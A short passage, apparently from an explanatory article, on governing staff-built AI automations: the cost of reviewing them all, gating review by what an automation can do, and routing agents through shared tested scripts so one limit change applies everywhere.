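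Reviewing every automation would take up much of the engineering time that staff-built automation was supposed to save. At two hours per review, 20,000 automations would take 40,000 hours, or about 22 people working for a year. Reviewing only the 4,000 in frequent use would take four to five people for a year, but might miss a rarely used one that can move a lot of money.

Whether an automation needs review depends more on what it can do than on how often people use it. According to OpenAI, BBVA advises giving staff secure places to experiment and always keeping people involved. A company could let anyone build automations that only read and draft, using data the builder is already allowed to see, and require an engineer's review before an automation can change shared records or send anything outside the company.

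Staff could also build their agents on the same tested scripts that the official invoice agent uses. The clerk's agent would then have to use the company's script to release an invoice, and the script would reject any difference above the current limit. When the finance manager lowered that limit to $20, she would only have to change it in one place to apply it to every agent that calls the script, including agents she doesn't know about.
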